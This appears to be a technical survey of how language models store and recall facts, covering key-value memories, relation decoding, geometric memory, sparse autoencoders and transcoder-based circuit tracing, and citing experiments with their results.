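A six-neuron network trained on this task only partly used the scheme. A couple of its neurons counted as evidence for valid names, as described, but others formed pairs that counted as evidence against invalid ones. These pairs give each first name a score and the matching surname the opposite score, for example +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, and +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. One neuron is active when the two scores add up to a positive number, and the other when the sum is negative. "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" each add up to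 zero and activate neither neuron, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1 and activates the first.

Two such neurons can recognise any number of names if no two athletes share a first name or surname and the scores are precise enough to tell the names apart. Networks with only two neurons learned this solution reliably if their scores started out negative, and otherwise needed extra help during training.

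The usual way to read a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most. Here, that would turn up only names that do not belong together, because a stored pair leaves both neurons inactive. To list the pairs, an inspector would have to look for scores that cancel. The scheme is also too limited to recall facts, since its output shows that a name is valid but not whose it is.

### Recall in stages

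In larger models, recalling a fact takes more than recognising a name and involves several components. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model, all of which it completed correctly. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they prevented the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and then about the subject.

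To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. They counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50% at the last token of the subject's name. For the embeddings of the name's own tokens, the best share averaged 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J. Early feed-forward layers contributed most of the increase. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark".

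The early layers therefore retrieve information about the subject regardless of the question. This is consistent with ROME, where the key represents the subject but not the relation. But the retrieved tokens are not a list of facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

In the last stage, attention heads usually extract the answer from the bundle. Geva and colleagues observed this in about 70% of predictions. The heads' weights often link subjects to attributes as well. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recall at the subject's last token.

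### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined fact extraction in Pythia 2.8B with a small set of handwritten prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Because attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, they could calculate how much each head adds to each answer's score and which tokens that contribution comes from.

They found that some heads read mainly the subject and promote its attributes, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads read mainly the relation and promote many countries, without favoring the right one. Some heads do both, and the feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt also promote countries in general. The model outputs Italy because the subject and the relation both contribute to its score, although most of the components could not produce the answer alone. The attention-only model that Nichani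 and colleagues constructed works in a similar way.

The heads that read the subject also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". The heads that read the relation likewise work independently of the subject. Replacing the outputs of the strongest ones with their outputs for other subjects did not reduce performance on average, though preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

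Other words in the prompt can also change the answer. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* that GPT-2 places the Eiffel Tower in Chicago if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. Llama 2 7B made the same mistake when the prompt repeated the sentence several times. Copying doesn't fully explain this, because words related to the wrong answer, such as "France" for "French", also caused errors. We would expect such errors if each word adds its own associations to a sum, but the experiments don't show which components of the model were responsible.

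When an answer is the sum of contributions from several components, an inspector should look for those contributions rather than a single stored pair. This means finding out which words each component responds to, which answers it promotes, and which other questions it promotes them for. Causal checks also become harder, because changing the head that promotes "basketball" would affect every prompt in which the head responds to a basketball player.

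### One map for a whole relation

If the subject's vector already contains the answer, the model only needs a way to extract it. Hernandez and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), tested whether a single linear map can do this for all subjects of a relation. For a relation *r*, a subject vector *s* from a middle layer and the output vector *o* that represents the answer, they used the approximation

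$$o\approx W_r s+b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is the Jacobian of the model's computation, a table of how much each output entry changes when we slightly change each input entry. The vector $b_r$ is a constant correction. For the relation "has the capital", the same $W_r$ and $b_r$ should turn the vector for France into one for Paris and the vector for Japan into one for Tokyo.

This map matched the model's behaviour better than the alternatives, which included a regression trained on examples and the same map applied to the subject's embedding before any layer had processed it. It worked less well for some relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO, where the model's computation is apparently nonlinear. For relations between word forms, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Llama 7B, $W_r$ worked nearly as well without the correction.

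The classifier that read athletes' sports from Pythia was a map of this kind, built from the weights of one attention head. Neither that head nor $W_r$ needs to contain a separate pair for each subject. The link between France and Paris is in the vector for France, and $W_r$ selects the part of that vector that concerns capitals.

An inspector can use such a map to list facts one relation at a time, by applying it to the vectors of many known subjects and comparing the results with a codebook of answers. The inspector must already know which relation to look for. The map also returns a vector for every input, so the comparison would produce a capital even for a subject that has none. The list shows what the model can recall, but not how the early layers put that information into the subjects' vectors.

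*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feed-forward layer can answer questions without storing any facts. In the paper's setting, each of *N* subjects has one answer for each of *R* relations. The paper constructs a one-layer transformer in which a subject's embedding consists of the codes for its *R* answers, and the feed-forward layer only selects the code that matches the relation in the question. The length of the embedding and the number of neurons grow in proportion to *R* log *N*, whereas the number of facts is *NR*. The facts are stored in the embedding table instead, which has an entry for every subject, so the model does not save parameters overall.

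Transformers trained on this task learned a similar solution. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained feed-forward layer and gave the subjects embeddings suited to an entirely new set of facts. The frozen layer selected the new answers without further training, so its neurons must have held a rule for selecting answers, and searching them would not have revealed the old pairs.

Stored pairs become useful again when the model must answer a question with several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", without writing out the intermediate answer. In one of the paper's constructions, the feed-forward layers look up every combination of subject and relation, so their width grows with the number of facts. In another, each embedding contains every answer reachable in *k* steps, so its length must be about $R^k$. A lower bound in the paper shows that a model too small for either construction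 cannot always answer correctly. If the model writes out each step, the small selector is enough again. Real names often span several tokens, so a language model might gather the facts in a middle layer rather than in the embedding table.

### Facts in the arrangement of embeddings

In the construction above, each subject's embedding still lists its own answers. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a form of storage in which the positions of all the embeddings relative to one another hold the facts. They contrast two ways to score whether item *v* follows item *u*, where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the items' embeddings:

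$$\text{associative: } e_u^{\top}W e_v\qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } e_u\cdot e_v$$

In the associative version, the embeddings are arbitrary and the matrix *W* is a linear associative memory. The geometric version has no matrix between the embeddings, so training has to move related embeddings closer together.

To find out which version models use, the researchers trained them to memorise a graph in which many paths of equal length lead away from a central node and share no other nodes. The models learned each link between neighbouring nodes as a separate fact, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end. The researchers then tested them on the remaining paths.

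A model that stored only a table of links would have to follow the path back one link at a time, for up to ten links, before giving its first answer. The models got no feedback on these intermediate steps, and the paper argues that the time needed to learn such a chain of lookups should grow exponentially with its length. Yet both transformers and Mamba, a different type of sequence model, reached accuracies as high as 100% on paths they had not been trained to follow, in graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. The models failed when the researchers froze the embeddings.

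The embeddings explain the success. If the nodes on one path have embeddings near (1, 0) and the nodes on another have embeddings near (0, 1), the last node of the first path has an inner product of about 1 with the first node of its own path and about 0 with the first node of the other. The model can then find the answer in one step, by choosing the neighbour of the centre most similar to the node in the question. In the trained models, the first and last nodes of a path were closer to each other than to those of other paths.

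Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not explain why the models preferred this arrangement. Training on questions about whole paths did not cause it, because it also appeared in models that had learned only the individual links. The models' weight matrices were also large enough to hold a table, according to the capacity results for random keys. The same kinds of network did store the links as a table on small graphs when the researchers froze the embeddings.

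A table is also quicker to learn. On one small graph, the table formed after two steps of gradient descent, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Finally, the geometric arrangement was not much simpler, since a table needs at most about twice as many bits for graphs with so few links.

The paper offers a partial explanation from a network made up only of embeddings. When trained on the links alone, the network arranged the nodes along the leading eigenvectors of the graph, which change slowly from one node to the next and so reflect the graph's overall shape. It did so even when the embeddings had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. But this network has no separate matrix to store a table in, so the result doesn't explain why a deeper model would learn a geometric arrangement when it could store a table.

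To inspect a geometric memory, one would compare all the embeddings to find the directions along which they are organised. Searching for high-scoring pairs could be misleading, because the two ends of a path score highly even though they never occurred together in training. It could also miss real links, because in some models neighbouring nodes were far apart while nodes two steps apart were close. The overall order in those models appeared only along certain directions. The researchers suspect that editing is also harder, since moving one embedding changes its relation to all the others, but they did not test this.

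These experiments used artificial graphs and small to medium-sized models trained from scratch, and it isn't clear how far the results extend to natural language. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix associative and geometric storage, and they know of no clear way to separate the two in a deep network. They think the associative view is enough for unrelated facts, and that the geometric view is needed only when facts depend on one another. A list of capitals, in which no entry follows from the others, could therefore still be stored as pairs.

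## What do sparse autoencoders recover from superposed activations?

Even if a layer stores countries and their capitals as key-value pairs, we can't list the pairs without a codebook that matches each key vector to the country it represents. Nobody has such a codebook for the directions inside a language model. Researchers often try to build one by training sparse autoencoders on the activations a model produces while it processes text.

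### Why sparsity can undo superposition

Suppose a model represents five features in a plane, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\ 0),\quad d_2=(0.31,\ 0.95),\quad d_3=(-0.81,\ 0.59),\quad d_4=(-0.81,\ -0.59),\quad d_5=(0.31,\ -0.95)$$

We observe the activation vector (−0.81, 0.59) and want to know how strongly each feature is present. The vector's two coordinates give two equations for five unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit. But if we know only one feature is present and strengths can't be negative, the answer must be feature 3 with a strength of 1, because only feature 3 points in that direction.

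The method fails when two features appear together. The sum of $d_1$ and $d_3$ is (0.19, 0.59), which is 0.62 times $d_2$. The sparsest explanation of this vector is feature 2, which is absent.

With more dimensions, directions can overlap less, which leaves room for more features at once. If no two directions have an inner product larger than μ in size, a vector has at most one explanation as a weighted sum of *k* or fewer directions, as long as

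$$(2k-1)\,\mu<1$$

If two different sums of at most *k* directions gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero. The inner product of this combination with the direction that has the largest coefficient, *c*, would then also be zero. But that direction contributes *c*, and the others together contribute at most (2*k* − 1)μ|*c*|, which is too little to cancel it. With overlaps of at most 0.1, a sum of five features therefore cannot equal any other sum of five or fewer. This guarantee covers the worst case, and typical sums can often include more features and still be unique.

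Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their small networks compress a list of feature strengths *x* into fewer dimensions and then try to restore it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important ones, in orthogonal directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, in two pairs with opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon, as in the example above.

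Earlier work had speculated about superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it and gave the hypothesis its usual form, which is that a network with sparse features behaves like a noisy version of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks.

### Encoding and naming one activation

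The argument from sparsity assumes that we know the directions. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them as well, using two matrices and two bias vectors:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is an activation vector from the language model and $\hat x$ is its reconstruction. Each entry of *z* belongs to one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. A latent is something the autoencoder has learned, whereas a feature is something the model represents, and the two need not match. Training minimises the average of

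$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

over activations from a large body of text. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries of *z* smaller.

Suppose training has found the pentagon. The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are then the five directions, and we set each encoder bias to −0.31 and the decoder bias to zero. The activation (−0.81, 0.59) has inner products of −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81 with the five directions. After the bias and the ReLU, only latent 3 is active, with a value of 0.69. The reconstruction is (−0.56, 0.41), which points in the right direction but is too short. The penalty also shortens the reconstruction. If a single latent reproduces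 a feature of strength *a*, the loss is smallest when the latent's value is *a* − λ/2 instead of *a*.

Several newer variants therefore limit how many latents are active instead of penalising the size of their activations. TopK keeps the *k* most active latents for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some vectors can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

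Researchers have to name latent 3 themselves, as they would a neuron, from the texts that activate it most. If those texts contain "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima", the name might be "capital cities". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical automated version of this method. One language model writes a description from up to 15 texts, and another uses it to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Half of those 100 texts do, so guessing would score 50%.

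### From features to stored pairs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present while the model processes a text. For "The capital of France is", the active latents might include one for France and, in later layers, one for Paris. The latents don't show which weights link the two, or any associations that the text doesn't trigger.

In the toy model, finding the feature directions in the activations also reveals the weights, because each input coordinate is a single feature and the matching column of the matrix *W* is that feature's direction. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats each column as a separate component, which the network needs only when the corresponding feature is active. The connection to the weights is less simple in a language model, where a layer links directions to other directions and neither set is labelled.

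To find the pairs in such a layer, we would need one dictionary for its inputs and another for its outputs. For a single matrix *W*, we could then score every input direction $d_a$ against every output direction $e_b$ as $e_b\cdot Wd_a$. We could list random pairs the same way if we had codebooks for both keys and values. With 73,728 latents on each side, a size that Korznikov and colleagues use, there would be about 5.4 billion scores, many of them affected by crosstalk.

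A feed-forward layer has no single score for each combination. Around a given input *x*, a small change along $d_a$ changes the output along $e_b$ by

$$\sum_i (e_b\cdot v_i)\,f'(k_i\cdot x)\,(k_i\cdot d_a)$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output vectors of neuron *i* in a plain layer, and $f'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The result depends on which neurons *x* activates, so the same two latents can have a strong link in one text and none in another. An investigator must either measure the links text by text or imitate the whole layer, as transcoders do. In both cases, confirming a pair still requires changing weights and checking what else changes.

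### Do the latents separate facts?

A useful sparse autoencoder should at least separate different facts about the same entity. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They ran the model on two cities, such as Toronto and Tokyo, and used a trained mask to choose which of Toronto's latent values to replace with Tokyo's. If the replaced latents represent only the country, the model should then place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

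For comparison, the researchers also replaced individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, and directions found by a supervised method trained to separate the two attributes. They tested four public autoencoders. Two of these, from Apollo Research, had also learned to preserve the language model's output. The results for changing the country in layer 1 were:

| Components replaced | Country changes | Continent stays | Knowledge left after reconstruction alone |
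|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 96% | 46% | 100% |
| Supervised directions | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| OpenAI (TopK) | 95% | 51% | 95% |
| Bloom (standard) | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| Apollo, output only | 84% | 24% | 67% |
| Apollo, output and later layers | 86% | 33% | 1% |

The supervised directions show that the model carries country and continent separately, a separation the autoencoders missed. OpenAI's autoencoder did about as well as the raw coordinates, and the others did worse. The last column gives the model's accuracy when its activation is replaced by the reconstruction, with no edit. The 1% is hard to reconcile with the same autoencoder's 86% success in changing the country. In layer 5, the corresponding figure was 84%. OpenAI's autoencoder was again the best at separating the two attributes in that layer, but it did not come close to the supervised method. The test covers one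 small model and early autoencoders.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared latents with knowledge neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *The Knowledge Microscope*, and their results were more favourable to latents. For each fact, they removed the most active latents and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Removing latents from the residual stream after the feed-forward layer reduced that probability by about 85%, almost twice as much as removing the neurons. Removing a single latent reduced it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron. The latents were also easier to describe, with an average interpretability score of about 0.6, four times that of the neurons.

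This comparison gives the latents an advantage. A latent in the residual stream can include contributions from many earlier layers, whereas a neuron is one unit of one layer. Chaudhary and Geiger found that replacing an activation with a reconstruction can also reduce the answer's probability by itself. A large drop in probability shows that the latent matters to this fact, but not whether it also affects other facts.

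Chen and colleagues tested how specific the latents are by choosing five relations and varying the share of inputs that concerned them. The latents linked to these relations were mostly inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose. Neurons were active even when the inputs contained no relevant facts. The latents therefore seem to distinguish kinds of facts better than neurons do. The researchers did not test individual facts this way because each fact activates so few latents that they might look separate by chance.

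The researchers also tried to trace latents back to the weights, using 1,500 invented private facts they had trained into the models. To erase a fact, they projected its latents back onto the layer's neurons and set the output weights to zero wherever the projection exceeded a threshold. The models then failed about 80% of the original questions and 70% of reworded ones, compared with 65% and 25% when the researchers erased whole neurons. They still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 20% when whole neurons were erased.

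This is an improvement, but an edit that fails 30% of unrelated questions still changes much more than one association. Chen and colleagues call their mapping from latents to weights suboptimal and suggest that matching the two may require an additional layer.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the dictionary can't be compared with them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from an average of about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, and their target for how many should be active at once was set to the correct number, which would be unknown for a real model.

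When all features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder variants explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth variant, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four variants explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

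The test is demanding because, with 20 features in 100 dimensions, the other 19 add crosstalk of about √19/10 = 0.44 to each feature's score. Even an encoder that used the true directions would often activate the wrong latents. But TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, at least when they were equally common. The other variants reconstructed the activations fairly well with directions that were mostly wrong.

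Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents. They doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did not clearly outperform partly random autoencoders on standard tests. But they also argue that these tests can't distinguish meaningful dictionaries from meaningless ones, so the results can't show that TopK has lost its advantage. On another artificial benchmark, with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

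### When features shrink or vanish

Even the right directions do not guarantee the right strengths. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an autoencoder without biases or a sparsity penalty, which uses the same matrix to encode and decode. If its latents have the true directions, the columns of $W_p$, then for features of strength *x* it returns

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_p^{\top}W_p\,x)$$

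Suppose one feature has its own dimension, while two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 respectively, the shared dimension contains only the difference, 0.2. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the feature that was strongest now appears weaker than the one that was weakest, and the third appears to be absent. No method could recover the original strengths from this activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

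In another of their examples, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation, and a better encoder could recover at least the first two features.

Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. In that case, if no two feature directions have a positive inner product, the true directions are an optimal solution and the autoencoder recovers every feature. If the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is also unique, apart from the order of the latents.

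They also state that true directions forming opposite pairs or polygons are optimal at any level of sparsity. This cannot be right for the three features in a plane if the autoencoder has a fourth latent. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, whereas the true directions do not. Without a sparsity penalty, the loss is no lower for the true directions than for these four. The examples still show what happens when an autoencoder finds the true directions.

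### Random dictionaries on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much the usual scores depend on learning the dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values, and compared them with fully trained ones. The results for BatchTopK in layer 12 were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
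| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 |

The editing score, much like Chaudhary and Geiger's test, averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The autoencoder whose directions stayed near their random starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

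That restriction still let the latents learn a great deal, though. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas random directions in this model have a similarity of only about 0.02. The autoencoders with truly fixed parts did worse at editing facts, and across all models and layers, full training was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons. In the other layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every autoencoder scored close to 0.5, so little can be learned about any of them from these comparisons.

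In a test of whether a single latent can detect a concept, random directions scored 0.69 and fully trained ones 0.72. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance, so finding a latent that responds to capital cities is weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent them. The experiment does not show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

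### Dictionaries of different sizes

The contents of the dictionary also depend on how many latents it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved.

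Some latents inserted from a larger dictionary into a smaller one duplicated existing latents and made reconstruction worse. Others improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder made larger reconstruction errors on texts that activated it.

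A larger dictionary may combine the features in a smaller one instead of adding features the smaller one missed. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one per combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information.

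Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the latents.

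The choice of dictionary therefore affects what counts as a key when listing associations. The key for a fact about Einstein might be a single latent in one dictionary and a combination of several in another. The parts of that combination resemble a list of facts about Einstein, but they also include the spelling of his name. They describe how the dictionary's directions overlap rather than how the model stores the facts.

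### Why rare facts are the hard case

Learning a rare feature does little to improve an autoencoder's reconstruction. In the artificial data with varying frequencies, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. We can calculate from the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used that the most common 9% of features account for 59% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An autoencoder that learns none of the rarest half can still explain almost as much of the variance.

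Many facts about particular people and places are in this rare half. Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders for real models on 500 million tokens. A name that occurs once in 20 million tokens would appear about 25 times in that much text, which is half the 50 activating texts used to check the description of one latent. Rarity makes features easier to tell apart, because they seldom occur together, but it also leaves the autoencoder few examples to learn from.

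The model may not represent every feature either. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that in toy models with limited width, the vectors for some features can have zero or near-zero length, even when all features are equally important. No dictionary learned from the activations could recover those features.

A rare entity can still be partly visible through common latents. The autoencoder might reconstruct the activation for a minor Russian poet as a sum of latents for poets, Russia and the nineteenth century. These latents describe the poet but don't distinguish one minor Russian poet from another, and a key for a fact about only one of them must distinguish them. The information that does so may be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

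### Discovery without a complete list

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an imperfect dictionary can still be useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. They accept that autoencoders often do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known beforehand. In one evaluation they cite, with 113 tasks such as recognising basketball players' names, classifiers that used latents did not outperform those that used the model's original activations.

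In the successes that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers start from an open question. In one, a language model had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers using a related sparse method found that latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. Peng and colleagues point out that once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can check it independently, so mistakes in the dictionary do less harm than when the latents themselves are used to detect or change something.

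The argument applies to stored associations too. A latent can suggest a key that nobody would have thought to try, and the investigator can then check it by querying or editing the weights. These checks can remove false entries from a list of associations, but they can't add entries that the dictionary missed. An autoencoder can therefore help find examples of what a model has stored, but it can't show that a particular association is absent.

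## Do learned replacements for a layer give better pairs than its own neurons?

A sparse autoencoder can provide candidate keys and values, but it doesn't show which key a layer links to which value. A transcoder is meant to learn these links. It is a wide network, with few units active at a time, trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Each unit has an input vector and an output vector, as a neuron does.

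### How a transcoder learns pairs

For a layer that turns an input *x* into an output *y*, a typical transcoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2$. Versions without the TopK limit add a sparsity penalty. An autoencoder for the same layer uses almost the same equations, but its input is *y*, the vector it has to reproduce, so its latents describe only the output. A transcoder's units read from *x* and write to $\hat y$, so their two vectors can serve as a key and a value.

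A layer with three neurons shows what a transcoder could add. Suppose the keys for France and Japan are orthogonal and have length 1, and each neuron's activation is its match with the input, or zero if the match is negative:

| Neuron | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k_{\text{France}}+k_{\text{Japan}}$ | $v_{\text{Paris}}+v_{\text{Tokyo}}$ |
| 2 | $k_{\text{France}}-k_{\text{Japan}}$ | $v_{\text{Paris}}-v_{\text{Tokyo}}$ |
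| 3 | $k_{\text{Japan}}-k_{\text{France}}$ | $v_{\text{Tokyo}}-v_{\text{Paris}}$ |

France activates neurons 1 and 2, whose outputs add up to twice the vector for Paris. Japan activates neurons 1 and 3, whose outputs add up to twice the vector for Tokyo. The layer gets both capitals right, although no single neuron stores either pair. A transcoder can produce the same outputs with one unit that maps France to Paris and another that maps Japan to Tokyo. This takes one active unit per country instead of two, so a sparsity limit favours it.

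But the transcoder can reproduce these outputs without computing them the way the layer does. Given the input $k_{\text{Japan}}-k_{\text{France}}$, the layer returns $2(v_{\text{Tokyo}}-v_{\text{Paris}})$ and the transcoder returns $2v_{\text{Tokyo}}$. If no training text produces such an input, training cannot correct the difference.

### From Dallas to Austin

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model. Each unit of their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ as the residual stream at layer ℓ, the units' activations and the imitated output are

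$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

A unit therefore has one key and a separate value for each layer it writes to.

The researchers replaced all feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, which had 10 million units. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly but with a confidence below 80%, which left out the easiest predictions.

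To study one prompt, they add the transcoder's error back at every layer and keep the attention weights and scaling factors from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, and the input to each unit is a sum of contributions from earlier units, the prompt's tokens and the added errors. Unit *s* contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to unit *t*. Here $a_s$ is the activation of *s*, and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how well its output vectors match the input vector of *t*, after attention has carried them to the right token if necessary. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

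In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, using a transcoder with 30 million units. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". They labelled the active units based on the texts that activate them and grouped units with similar roles. In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, and units for the word "capital" activate units that promote naming a capital. The Texas units and the capital-naming units together lead to units that promote "Austin". They found that a shortcut contributes to the answer as well as this two-step route.

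The association between Texas and Austin therefore lies in the match between the output vectors of one group of units and the input vectors of another. Since these vectors are fixed, one could in principle list all such links without a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, but interference often made the weights between units harder to interpret than the graphs. They did use the weights to explain how the model adds small numbers. Crosstalk thus reappears in the replacement, where two units can have overlapping vectors even if the model never uses them together.

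Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California units from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These changes to the output are the best evidence for the graph, because the intervention method guarantees some of the effects on intermediate units. The researchers changed activations on one prompt and left the weights alone, so this was not a full causal check of a stored pair.

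Much of the computation remains unexplained. Simplifying a graph typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links remain. Nobody can interpret the errors that the method adds back, and the graph doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, an outside replication, supports the claim that the method can find interesting structure but suggests that sparse replacements may break a mechanism down differently.

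### Neurons on the same tests

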